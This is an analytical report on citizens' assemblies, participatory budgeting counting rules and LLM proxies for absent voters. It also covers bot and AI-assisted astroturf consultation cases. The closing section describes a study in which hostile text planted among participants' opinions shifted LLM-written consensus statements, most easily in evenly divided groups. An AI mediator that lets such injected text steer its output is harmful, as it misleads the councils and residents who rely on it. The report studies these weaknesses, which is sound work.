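The question given to the members also limited their answer. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that members would consider how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient, which assumes that the county should use it. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to stop the county's use of AI, came to see this as "completely not an option". She may have found the arguments for AI persuasive, but she had also joined a process that was not set up to recommend a ban. Youngblood replies that an assembly needs a specific question to give the council useful guidance, and that facilitators had to keep to what the county controls. This is a fair reason to set aside the national debate about data centres, but a weaker reason to leave out whether the county should use AI at all, because the county does control that.

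The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*. One won every vote: the county should use AI only if it is the best solution, after considering factors such as the scale of the problem and the tool's accuracy. Few people would argue for using a worse solution, so this gives officials little to act on. Seven others won more than 95%, which means that at most one of the 29 members voted against them. Several were much more demanding:

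- If an algorithm's result harms a resident, a county employee must check it by hand and offer a way to appeal.
- The county must tell residents at once, in plain language or with an obvious banner, when they are dealing with an AI system.
- The county must audit its AI systems, with riskier ones audited at a frequency that reflects their risk.

The final report also included several dozen proposals that won a majority but less than 80%, and labelled them as having "broad support". This was a good decision, since it lets the council see what the 80% threshold excluded. The voting method was more questionable. Members voted anonymously but could watch the count change on a big screen, so late voters knew which way the vote was going. It would have been easy to hide the count until everyone had voted.

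### The county's response so far

The council had agreed in advance to receive the recommendations formally and, according to Mehr Demokratie, to respond to them. Assembly members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), though this recognition commits it to very little. Councilmember Jared Mead told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away.

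Mead and Nehring were still promoting the assembly in the autumn. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* announces an online event with both councilmembers on 2 November. It describes the 35 recommendations but mentions no county rule resulting from them. Four months is a short time for a legislature to act, and some of the proposals need money. Youngblood considers the proposals easy to implement and says they do not involve things like creating a new department. But one of the largest would create an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would need staff and the power to see contracts.

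FIDE North America, which promotes assemblies, was due to advise on the design of the process and to evaluate it, so its evaluation will not be fully independent. The county could make its response easier to judge by publishing whether it accepted, changed or rejected each of the 35 recommendations, with a reason and a date.

### Where AI and opinion mapping fit in

Citizens' assemblies mostly use software to select their members. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation alone had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels. Civic Genius used a tool called Panel in Snohomish. Using AI in the assembly itself is a newer idea. It could help with tedious jobs such as transcribing discussions at five tables at once, summarising them overnight and combining overlapping proposals into a draft.

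These summaries carry the same risks as summaries of written comments, but forty assembly members who meet again the next morning can remember what they said and correct the text more easily than 5,000 people who left comments on a website.

Combining proposals can hide disagreements between members. In Snohomish, members debated whether employees should disclose their use of AI in emails or not use it for emails at all. An AI summariser might reasonably combine both proposals under "limits on AI in email", and members would then be unable to vote for one over the other. Organisers should therefore merge proposals only with members' approval, and should keep the originals.

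Opinion mapping can include people who were not selected for an assembly. Austria's national climate assembly, which met over six weekends in 2022 and produced 93 recommendations, used Polis to let the wider public contribute. The combination is attractive because anyone can offer ideas through Polis and assembly members have weeks to consider them.

The results are hard to interpret when Polis and the assembly disagree. Suppose 80% of Polis participants support a lower speed limit, but 60% of the assembly rejects it after hearing from engineers. The members may have learned something the public has not, or the Polis participants may have been mostly cyclists. If the organisers present the 80% to members as public opinion, they bring back the self-selection that random selection was meant to reduce. They can reduce this risk by using Polis early, as a source of ideas and objections, and removing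 the percentages before members see them. A random-sample survey could later test whether the wider public accepts the assembly's recommendations.

### The case against relying on assemblies

The most obvious weakness of assemblies is their small size. Defenders reply that an assembly is not meant to measure opinion as precisely as a poll, and that 40 people can find a problem with a policy that a survey of 4,000 would never reveal. This is a good reason to use an assembly to write and examine proposals, but it does not justify reporting that "80% of residents" support them.

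Cost keeps assemblies small. Paying $500 to each of the 29 members who finished came to $14,500, but Civic Genius also had to pay for the letters, the venue, childcare and eight facilitators, with donations from five foundations. The members' payment worked out to about $12.50 an hour, below Washington State's minimum wage. Paying everyone in the county $500 would cost about $435 million. Supporters can fairly compare the cost of an assembly with that of a bad technology contract, but a county can afford assemblies on only a few questions a year.

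The influence of organisers and experts grows with the difficulty of the subject. France's climate convention, which met in 2019 and 2020, had a committee to set the agenda and procedures, 19 technical experts and six legal experts who helped turn members' ideas into legal text, according to *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*. The prime minister nominated the committee's two co-chairs. The 150 citizens could hardly have written draft laws without such help, but outsiders cannot easily tell which ideas were the members' own. At the prime minister's request, the convention also had three guarantors, who watched over its impartiality and reported after every session. A city could appoint guarantors on a smaller scale, or at least publish the list of speakers and let members call others.

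Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter". He rejected three of the 149 as soon as he received them, and the government weakened or delayed many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's handling of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. The UK's Parliament, by contrast, had not promised to adopt any of its climate assembly's recommendations.

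These may be unusually hard cases. In its 2020 study of deliberative processes, the OECD found that public authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of the 55 cases with data, all of them in 36% and none in 11%. These figures are encouraging but probably overstate the influence of such processes. Organisers are more likely to keep records of a success, and an authority can raise its adoption rate by asking about matters on which it is already willing to act. A simple count also gives every recommendation the same weight. If Snohomish County adopted all 35 recommendations except the oversight board, its adoption rate would be 97%, but no independent body would check whether it followed the other 34.

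*Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* includes assemblies with the power to decide, rather than only advise, among existing designs. But if an assembly makes a bad decision, voters cannot remove its members afterwards as they could remove a councillor. In some places, elected officials keep the final decision but must respond to the assembly's recommendations. In Belgium's German-speaking community, which set up a permanent assembly in 2019, the parliament must debate recommendations with the members and give reasons for any it rejects. The Brussels region, which has a permanent climate assembly, must also explain publicly what it will do with the recommendations. Paris goes further by letting its permanent assembly draft a text for the city council to vote on, and in July 2024 the council passed one on homelessness.

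A duty to answer works best when the report is open about disagreement. In December 2025, an assembly in Boulder, Colorado, gave the city council and planning board 15 majority recommendations on neighbourhood planning and a minority report on a single issue, according to the City of Boulder. Snohomish's environmental appendix served a similar purpose, but it depended on the facilitators agreeing to print it. If the rules include a right to a minority report from the start, dissenters don't need the organisers' permission, and officials have to answer the objection as well as the recommendation.

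## Participatory budgeting: turnout, counting rules and models that predict absent voters

In participatory budgeting, a council sets money aside first and promises to spend it on what residents choose, whereas a council that only has to answer an assembly can still say no. Porto Alegre, in Brazil, began the practice in 1989, and more than 7,000 jurisdictions have since adopted it, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). Greensboro, North Carolina, offers about $100,000 per district, while Paris allocated about €75 million in 2023.

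### From a proposal to a finished project

Most cities with participatory budgeting repeat the same cycle every year or two. Residents propose projects, officials check whether each is legal and feasible, residents vote, and the city builds the winners. In one Kraków cycle, officials had until 9 June to publish the results of their checks, and voting ran from 19 September to 3 October, according to Radio Kraków's *Padł rekord. Tak wielu propozycji do budżetu obywatelskiego Krakowa jeszcze nie było*. In 2025, residents of Szczecin, also in Poland, chose 26 of 114 projects to share 20 million złoty, according to the City of Szczecin's *SBO 2026* (2025).

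The checks give officials a power much like a Polis moderator's, because a project they reject never reaches the ballot. The City of Poznań's *Załącznik nr 3 Wyciąg z raportu ewaluacji Poznańskiego Budżetu Obywatelskiego 2026* (2026) covers both the checks and the city's appeals process. Some cities also let residents narrow the list. In Barcelona in 2021, residents gave nearly 48,000 endorsements to decide which 204 projects would go to the final vote. While residents are endorsing projects, the order in which a website shows them can matter as much as it does on Polis, and *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) treats that order as a question of fairness.

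Projects that win a vote still have to be built. In Kraków, ZDMK's *Raport II kwartał 2026 edycja dwunasta* (2026) lists a repaired pavement on one side of Augustiańska Street and a finished road shoulder. Two projects to replace concrete were still at the design stage, with plans due in October and November. A public list like this lets voters check whether the city is building what it promised.

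Participatory budgeting votes differ from opinions as evidence because projects must compete for a fixed budget. In Bowling Green, participants could support trails, housing and farmland without giving anything up. The votes also decide how real money is spent. *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (Notes from Poland, 2025) quotes an expert who credits some of the Polish schemes' success to 1990s reforms that gave municipalities broad control of their own budgets, so residents' choices had real effects.

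But voters often don't have to choose between projects, which compete only when the votes are counted. Many ballots let people approve as many projects as they like, and in one Polish vote some people approved all 64. Voters are also spending money the city has already set aside, so their choices show which of the listed projects they prefer, not whether they would pay more tax for them or would rather spend the money on something that wasn't on the list.

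### Who votes

Turnout is usually low. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) describes it as far below turnout in referendums and national elections. The figures below are rounded. The Aarau count comes from *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), and the count for Wieliczka, a Polish municipality near Kraków, comes from *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023).

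| Place and year | People who took part | Rough share of residents |
|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre, 2002 | 30,000 at public assemblies | 2% |
| Paris, 2014 | 40,000 | 2% |
| New York, 2017 | 100,000, in 31 council districts | 2% |
| Aarau, Switzerland, 2023 | 1,800 | 8% |
| Wieliczka, 2023 | 6,600 | 10% |

The places are not strictly comparable because people in Porto Alegre had to attend a meeting, while Parisians could vote online. Paris also increased its turnout over the following years, partly by letting schoolchildren vote.

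Low turnout would matter less if voters resembled other residents, and the evidence on this is better than one might expect. In Porto Alegre, participants were poorer and less educated than the city's average resident, the reverse of the usual pattern, probably because the assemblies decided on things poor districts lacked, such as sewers and paved roads. In New York, surveys of voters in 2015 found that about one in ten was under 18 and that nearly a quarter faced some barrier to voting in ordinary elections, such as age or citizenship.

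Online voting changes who takes part but doesn't always change which projects win. Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg compared online and offline voters in a very large participatory budgeting vote in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul in 2014. The two groups differed demographically but wanted much the same projects. This is reassuring about online voting, but the comparison doesn't establish what residents who didn't vote wanted.

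### Organised supporters

When few people vote, a group that can bring out a few hundred supporters has a great advantage. In Wieliczka, 3,328 of the 6,586 voters chose only one project. Many of them may have liked only one idea, but a parent or club member who had been asked to vote would probably also choose just one. Kraków may also have had an organized campaign, because two projects to replace concrete came from different districts but shared a slogan about breaking with concrete.

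Institutions with regular users are also well placed to win votes. In Tarnów, the public library's project to buy e-books and new titles received the most votes, according to Radio Kraków's *Tarnów. Mieszkańcy wybrali projekty budżetu obywatelskiego. Najwięcej głosów dla biblioteki*. Councillor Maciej Aleksander argued that if such projects keep winning for at least three years, the city should pay for them from its ordinary budget and leave room for other ideas.

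None of this is improper, but it affects what a result means even when no votes are fake. A library's win is useful evidence that several hundred people cared enough to vote for it, but weaker evidence that most residents would prefer the library to a crossing near a school whose parents never organised.

### Effects on spending and welfare

The best evidence that participatory budgeting changes people's lives comes from Brazil. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* notes that researchers have linked participatory budgeting to better sanitation and lower infant mortality. Sónia Gonçalves found in 2014 that Brazilian municipalities using it spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, and that their infant mortality fell.

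Boulding and Wampler (2010) also found a shift in spending but little sign that it had improved well-being. Four years later, Touchton and Wampler found lower infant mortality in cities with participatory budgeting, especially those that had kept it for many years. Both results could be right if sewers and clinics take a long time to save lives. But the cities may also have differed to begin with, since left-wing mayors were more likely to adopt participatory budgeting and might have spent more on health anyway. The researchers adjusted for such differences as far as their data allowed, but the cities that adopted the practice were not chosen at random, so this explanation is hard to rule out.

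A wealthy city should be careful about expecting similar benefits, because Porto Alegre's residents were deciding on basic services that many of them lacked. In Aarau, by contrast, residents divided 50,000 Swiss francs, or about 28 francs per voter.

### How the count changes the result

Ten voters have 100,000 to spend. Six live in the north and want both northern projects, and four live in the south and want the southern one.

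| Project | Cost | Votes | Counting by most votes | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern playground | 50,000 | 6 | Funded | Funded |
| Northern cycle path | 50,000 | 6 | Not left out | Left out |
| Southern garden | 40,000 | 4 | Left out | Funded |

Most cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. In this example, that gives the north everything. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter a virtual 10,000, which can pay only for projects that voter supported. The playground's six supporters pay about 8,333 each and have 10,000 left between them, far too little for the cycle path. The four southerners have exactly the 40,000 they need. The method therefore protects sizeable minorities, much as justified representation does when choosing statements for a report.

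Unspent money, like the 10,000 left over here, is a common problem. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) finds that in real votes the method on its own spends only 45% of the budget on average. Cities therefore combine it with a second procedure. In one version, a program raises everybody's virtual share by one unit at a time and repeats the count, stopping before the winning projects would cost more than the city has. This doesn't change the result in the example, because by the time shares are large enough for the northerners to afford both of their projects, at about 16,667, the three projects together would cost 140,000, which is over the budget.

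Raising the shares can still leave the city building only a project that few voters want. Suppose nine of ten voters want a swimming pool that costs the full budget of 100,000, and the tenth wants a bench for 10,000. The tenth voter's share covers the bench, while the other nine are 10,000 short of the pool. Once shares rise enough for the nine to buy the pool, the two projects together exceed the budget, so the program stops and the city builds only the bench. To guard against this, Wieliczka's rules compared the outcome with the standard result and switched to the standard result if more voters preferred it.

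### Equal shares in practice

In April 2023, Wieliczka held the first public vote to use the method, with 1 million złoty for environmental projects. Each voter's share began at about 151 złoty and rose to 313 as the program repeated the count. Flis and colleagues then applied the standard count to the same ballots.

| | Equal shares | Standard count |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who got none of the projects they chose | 18% | 28% |
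| Winning projects per voter, among those they chose | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a winning project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

Under the standard rule, the southern part of the municipality would have received nothing. The team that calculated this includes the method's inventors, but others can check the calculations in its published technical report. Another weakness is that people knew how the municipality would count their votes and might have filled in their ballots differently under the standard rule.

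The municipality also had to explain some awkward defeats. One educational path cost 100,000 złoty, and its supporters started with enough virtual money to pay for it. But 43% of them had also voted for a more popular scheme to restore green areas, which used up 40,000 of their złoty, and five other projects took 22,700 more, leaving them with 93,900. Another project, costing 50,000, fell two złoty short, but the city could not have paid for it anyway because the winners had already used all but about 5,000 of the real budget.

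These cases also show how a resident might vote strategically. Someone who expects a popular project to win anyway can leave it off their ballot and save their share for something else, but if too many people do this, the project loses.

The counting rule made an even bigger difference in Aarau. Voters distributed ten points among 33 projects, and equal shares funded 17 of them. The standard count would have funded only seven, which were more expensive on average. Every district received some money under equal shares. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) reports that Winterthur in Switzerland, Assen in the Netherlands and Świecie in Poland have also used the method, and cites research in which voters consistently judged its outcomes fairer.

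*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) applied both counting rules to 35 votes from 2019 to 2022 and found equal shares fairer but harder to explain, with slightly lower average satisfaction. In Wieliczka, the average voter did better under equal shares. The results may differ because satisfaction was measured differently. A method that picks many small projects scores well when every project counts the same, but worse when big projects count for more.

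*Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) finds that equal shares is likely to drop some of the four most popular projects in favour of cheaper, less popular ones. Whether that is a fault depends on what the city wants from the vote. Twenty benches and flower beds may please more people than one good playground, but each person may benefit less. A council that mainly wants to find the city's top priority could reasonably prefer the standard count, as long as it accepts that the same majority may win everything.

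### Help with proposals and rules

Cities can use AI well before the vote. An LLM could group a thousand proposals by topic and flag duplicates, though merging proposals can hide disagreements, as it can in an assembly. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of a tool that helps people develop projects together and helps voters understand them. Such a tool could help someone who has a good idea but has never written a budget. The city would still need to check that the tool does not turn every proposal into the kind of project most common in its training data.

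*Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) uses LLMs to invent counting rules. The system generates candidate rules and refines them over repeated rounds to improve both total benefit and fairness. A rule found this way might score better than equal shares. But a city has to explain its rule to the people whose projects lost, as officials in Wieliczka had to do when a project lost by two złoty.

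### Predicting the votes of absent residents

A more radical proposal is to have AI estimate how people who didn't vote would have voted. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes several attempts to train LLMs to act as a person's proxy in a democratic process.

One of these, in Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed them pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues then fine-tuned six LLMs, adjusting part of each model with examples that described a participant's age, sex, education, location and politics and gave one of their choices. The models learned from half of the participants and predicted the choices of the other half from their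 descriptions.

The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually beat a simple rule that people always choose the proposals of the candidate on their side. They also did better than chance when both proposals came from the same candidate, where party loyalty can't predict the choice.

All six models predicted left-wing participants more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a university education more accurately than those without. These gaps remained even after the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group, so more balanced recruitment would not be enough to remove them. Some models were more accurate for men and others for women. The models also sometimes changed their answer when the two proposals swapped places, in some cases more than 30% of the time.

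Predictions for individuals can be poor and still add up to a good estimate of the group. The study measured each proposal's win rate:

W_i = Σ_j w_ij / Σ_j (w_ij + w_ji)

Here w_ij is the number of times people chose proposal i over proposal j, so W_i is the share of its contests that proposal i won. Win rates from a sample of 5% of the 267 participants explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding the model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%.

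This large gain came from a sample of 5% of the group, which is only 13 people. They made roughly 425 choices, so each proposal appeared in about 13 contests, and a few unusual answers could change its result a lot. When the sample was 25%, or about 67 people, the models added only 7 to 10 percentage points. A city might get much of the same improvement by persuading a few dozen more residents to answer.

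The samples were also random draws from the 267 participants, but in a real budget vote, residents decide for themselves whether to take part. A model trained on those voters' choices would reproduce their peculiarities in its predictions for everyone else.

### AI and budget ballots

Budget ballots are harder to predict than a choice between two proposals. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used ballots from an experiment in which 180 university students chose among 24 projects for Zurich. The researchers asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 to vote on the same list, with and without a description of each student's stated interests.

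When everybody had to pick five projects, GPT-4 matched about one or two of a student's picks without the description (an overlap of about 18%) and a little more than two with it (30%). Picking at random would match about one. The combined rankings agreed more closely than the individual picks. With descriptions, GPT-4 put roughly 77% of project pairs in the same order as the students did. LLaMA-2 without descriptions did no better than chance.

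Several of the errors would matter in a city. Without descriptions of the voters, GPT-4 heavily favoured transport, apparently on the assumption that students want bicycle lanes. With descriptions, its simulated voters were more self-interested than the real students, giving more votes to their own district and favourite topic. The models' votes were also less varied, and changing the order or numbering of the list changed the results. Each simulated ballot came with a convincing reason for its choices, so nobody would have noticed these errors by reading individual ballots. Cost had more influence on the models' votes than on those of the students, who tended to choose the more expensive projects.

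Majumdar and colleagues tested six LLMs on the real vote in Aarau. The average match with individual ballots was only 5.7%, compared with 84.5% for American presidential elections. But the match for winning projects was 69.9% under equal shares and another proportional rule. The researchers conclude that fair counting rules make results more resistant to AI errors.

The counting rule probably explains much of that resistance. Cheap projects need little support under equal shares, so they tend to win whoever votes. When the researchers removed 80% of the voters without replacing them, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. A good match between the winners is therefore weak evidence that the AI accurately predicted the absent voters' preferences. A conventional prediction model also did slightly better than the LLMs.

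The study found that AI stand-ins restored more of the original result when they replaced people likely to abstain than when they replaced people at random. It identified likely abstainers by their low interest in politics, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions. But all of them had voted and answered surveys, because the comparison required their actual ballots. People who never vote or answer surveys could be quite different.

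The newest model in these experiments dates from early 2025, and a current one would probably do better. It would still need information about the residents whose votes it predicts, and cities often have the least information about the people they most want to include.

### Habermolt

Residents can also appoint an AI representative themselves. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps a written record of their views. The agent can then act without the user, checking the open topics at regular intervals, joining those it judges it knows enough about, and writing an opinion on the user's behalf.

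Agents can also propose statements for the whole group, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. When somebody adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents revise them. Users can change their record, opinions or rankings at any time, and the site recalculates the result. Once a week it emails each user about the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

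By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues compared opinions that agents wrote on their own with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. Average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.745 for opinions written without an interview and 0.649 for those written after one. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Opinions from agents with longer records were, if anything, slightly more alike.

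The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. But it fits what Yang and colleagues found in Zurich. When a model has little information about someone's view of a subject, it seems to give its default answers instead. A council could then mistake one model's defaults for broad agreement among residents.

The weekly email is a sensible safeguard, but the LLM chooses which action to show by comparing it with the user's record, so it cannot detect a mistake in the record itself. The email also works only if people read it, and they joined the site partly to save time.

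### Whether a prediction counts as participation

There are some reasonable arguments for counting predictions of how absent residents would vote. Leaving these residents out favours people with more time or better-organised friends. Pollsters already adjust their samples to represent people who did not answer, and elected councillors regularly decide for absent residents. If a model could show that young tenants would have chosen different projects, a city that ignored the result would be choosing to disregard their preferences.

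But unlike a pollster's adjusted estimate, a budget vote decides which projects the city funds. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, 8,000 vote, and a model fills in ballots for the other 92,000. If the model wrongly assigns 5% of those ballots to cycle paths, it adds 4,600 false votes, more than half as many as residents cast. The predicted ballots could outweigh the real ones, and whoever chose the model or its training data could influence the result for every project.

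A prediction also leaves out what people do when they take part. Voters can learn that a project costs too much, listen to a neighbour or vote in a way nobody expected. They can also refuse to vote because they think the list of projects is bad. A model that fills in their ballots records that protest as support for a project. Majumdar and colleagues say that AI should not replace people who deliberately abstain, but a city has no reliable way to tell them apart from people who were just busy.

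Consent matters here because a Habermolt user chooses an agent and can correct or dismiss it, much as a shareholder appoints a proxy. A resident whom the city simulates without asking can do none of these things. If the Habermolt user also approved each ballot before it counted, the process could fairly be called assisted voting.

Predictions are better used as a warning than counted as votes. A city could publish its estimate of how absent groups would have voted beside the real result, and a large gap would be a reason to ask those residents directly. Majumdar and colleagues similarly write that the goal of AI representation should be to become obsolete by bringing people back.

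### What residents of Culver City asked for

Culver City, California (population about 40,000), asked its residents how to get more of them involved in the budget. It held two citizens' assemblies in 2026, each with 30 members, according to the City of Culver City's *Culver City Receives Report on First Civic Assembly* (2026). The May assembly identified what kept people away, and the July assembly made 42 recommendations for addressing those problems.

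Culver City sends about 10,000 invitations for each assembly and pays the members, according to the city's *Civic Assemblies*. The great majority of members had never attended a city budget meeting, according to its *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026*. An open survey on the budget that spring drew 373 responses, which the city's *Budget Survey Results Highlight Community Priorities* (2026) presents as support for its existing approach. Answering the survey took far less effort than serving on an assembly, but the city could not use it to ask respondents why their neighbours had not replied.

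The members found that many people did not know how the budget worked or how to comment on it, and some doubted that commenting made any difference. One member, who had followed city affairs for 15 years, said, "I quickly realized I have no idea how this place functions." *The Civic Assembly Report Offers a Statistical Reflection of Community, Priorities* (Martin-Straw, 2026) cites a similar line from the final report, that democracy is hard to deliver if most residents don't know how to give their views.

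These were the five recommendations with the most support:

- Hold events where people already gather or use city services.
- Document how residents' comments shape the budget.
- Organise neighbourhood ambassadors who pass information in both directions.
- Publish data showing how the budget changed and why.
- Give residents specific requests to respond to.

Each member had three votes to spread over the list. If only the July group voted, there were 90 votes for 42 recommendations, so those near the bottom may have had one supporter or none. The top five are a better guide to what the group wanted.

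None of the five proposals involves using a model to predict what absent residents think. One would have the city show what it did with residents' comments, another would have it publish how the budget changed, and the other three would make it easier to take part. AI could help with some of this, for example by explaining a budget in plain language or tracing a comment to a decision. But the members had also been asked how to increase participation, so they had little reason to propose a way to do without it.

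The assemblies were expensive for a small city. The council had set a limit of $230,000 when it planned for a single group of 30, according to the City of Culver City's *City Council Meeting Summary, December 1, 2025* (2025). The assemblies' recommendations are only advisory, but the council promised a public reply, scheduled for 28 September 2026, that would give a reason for each recommendation the city could not carry out.

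## Manipulation and capture: tests and known cases

The risk of manipulation depends on who attempts it and which process the city uses. Unless Culver City checked identities, one person with 400 fake identities could have outnumbered everyone who answered its open budget survey. That person would have found it much harder to get into the city's invitation-only assemblies.

| Who acts | What they need | Most exposed process | Main kind of evidence |
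|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with fake identities | A form that accepts unverified responses | Open online consultations | Official records |
| Organised residents | A few hundred willing people | Open platforms and votes with low turnout | Comparisons of texts, simulations |
| The convener | Control of the question, the moderation or the report | Any, but especially assemblies, whose members rely on the organisers for information | Records of past processes |
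| The supplier of the AI | Control of the model or its instructions | AI mediation and AI summaries | Tests of models |

### Fake participants

The clearest recorded case comes from a national consultation that the UK government held on new limits on tobacco and vaping between 12 October and 6 December 2023. The government received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 of them as the work of bots, according to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The data from the rejected responses did not fit the path that a person filling in the form would follow, and many identical responses arrived in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses.

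Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore later investigated the case (University of Bath, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports what they learned from a freedom of information request. None of the rejected responses contained a written comment. Nearly all answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of those responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted the rejected responses, about three quarters of all responses would have opposed the restrictions even if every genuine respondent had supported them. The remaining 27,921 responses strongly favoured a ban, which went ahead.

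This was a crude attack. The Guardian called the senders AI bots, but the government mentions only automated programs, and ticking the same boxes 90,000 times doesn't require AI. An LLM could have filled in the form's 27 comment boxes differently each time, which would have defeated a search for duplicates but not the checks on form data and internet addresses. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that coordinated AI personas could even fake a consensus across political divides. Polis would be an obvious target, because it highlights statements with support in every group. The warning is about a possibility, though, and the UK case is not evidence that anyone has used AI personas this way in a consultation.

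Fake responses can also carry real people's names. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas appliances. It had received more than 20,000 emailed comments opposing them. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software company, to deliver the comments. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that agency staff grew suspicious of the language and metadata and contacted roughly 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment.

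Those three replies are good evidence that something went wrong, but they don't show how often. Even if the five had been a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People who discover that someone has used their name may also be more likely to reply. According to Government Technology, CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If so, the whole total could have come from 4% of them agreeing to send a message. The agency never established that AI wrote the emails. One more vote for the rules would have tied the board, but the count doesn't show whether the emails changed a member's mind.

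In the Bay Area, the Common Sense Coalition used another AI-assisted platform, Speak4, to email the regional air board about pollution rules. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed at least ten of the emails were sent without the consent of the people named in them. The Sierra Club campaigns for such rules and so isn't neutral, but the confirmation came from the newspaper.

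### Organised residents

Campaigns more often mobilise real people who mean what they send. When Australia consulted on vaping reforms, 26% of submissions from individual vape users contained text from a template that the tobacco and vaping industry had circulated, as Davey (2023) reports in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*. Researchers found the copied passages by comparing texts.

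Someone who copies a template may agree with every word of it, so a government has no good reason to discard the submission. The copying matters because it hid the campaign's source. The consultation required people to declare conflicts of interest, but the industry's arguments escaped that rule because individuals submitted them. A fair report would record one argument with several hundred supporters and name the organisation that wrote it.

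Organised groups can also crowd out other people's arguments, just as they can win budget votes when turnout is low. Two simulations from 2026 estimate how much crowding out occurs. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) models a poll of 1,000 people who vote one after another. Before voting, each person sees up to 20 arguments on each side. People can write their own arguments and link them to existing ones. The software ranks an argument higher if it has many endorsements or if it links to other arguments with many endorsements.

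The researchers assumed that everybody has a verified identity and one vote, which rules out fake participants. They then added a coalition whose members all submit the same narrow set of reasons. They measured coverage, the share of all the reasons raised so far that appear on a voter's list. When the coalition made up a quarter of participants, coverage fell from about 81% to 46% or 34%, depending on how the software weighted links.

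Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, repeated the exercise with a ranking that the software updates after every vote. These are the averages for two questions:

| Coalition's share of participants | Coverage if a link counts for more when more people make it | Coverage if every link counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 81% |
| 5% | 71% | 59% |
| 15% | 52% | 34% |
| 25% | 37% | 22% |

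The rule in the middle column stops one campaigner from borrowing all the popularity of a well-liked argument. It helps considerably, but coverage still falls by more than half on average, and some voters are affected much more than others. With a coalition of 15% under this rule, 58% of voters saw fewer than half the reasons on at least one side of the question.

Most of the harm came from repetition. When Syed and colleagues simulated a coalition of 25% that wrote just as much but gave varied reasons, coverage fell only to 75%. A city could therefore limit the damage by merging repeated arguments, as long as it keeps count of their supporters.

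If 2% of a city of 100,000 take part, a quarter of participants is only 500 people, and a coalition of 5% is 100, which a sports club could organize. However, the simulated people wrote from templates and voted according to opinions fixed at the start. The simulations therefore show reasons disappearing from view, but not whether seeing those reasons would have changed real voters' decisions.

### Hostile text in an AI mediator's input

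An AI mediator has to read whatever participants write, so a participant can write something meant to influence the software instead of the other people. Restricting access does not solve this, because the system is meant to take contributions from the public.

Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues tested for manipulation using opinions from the Habermas Machine's British participants. They replaced one opinion in each small group with a hostile text, then had seven LLMs write consensus statements with and without it. An attack counted as a success if the statement no longer leaned the same way. Attacks on the unprotected models often succeeded. All seven models were easiest to shift when the group was evenly divided, which is when a council most needs a mediator it can trust. In nearly every model, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties also worked better than attacks favouring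 those of left-wing pro-independence parties, so the weakness may help some political causes more than others.

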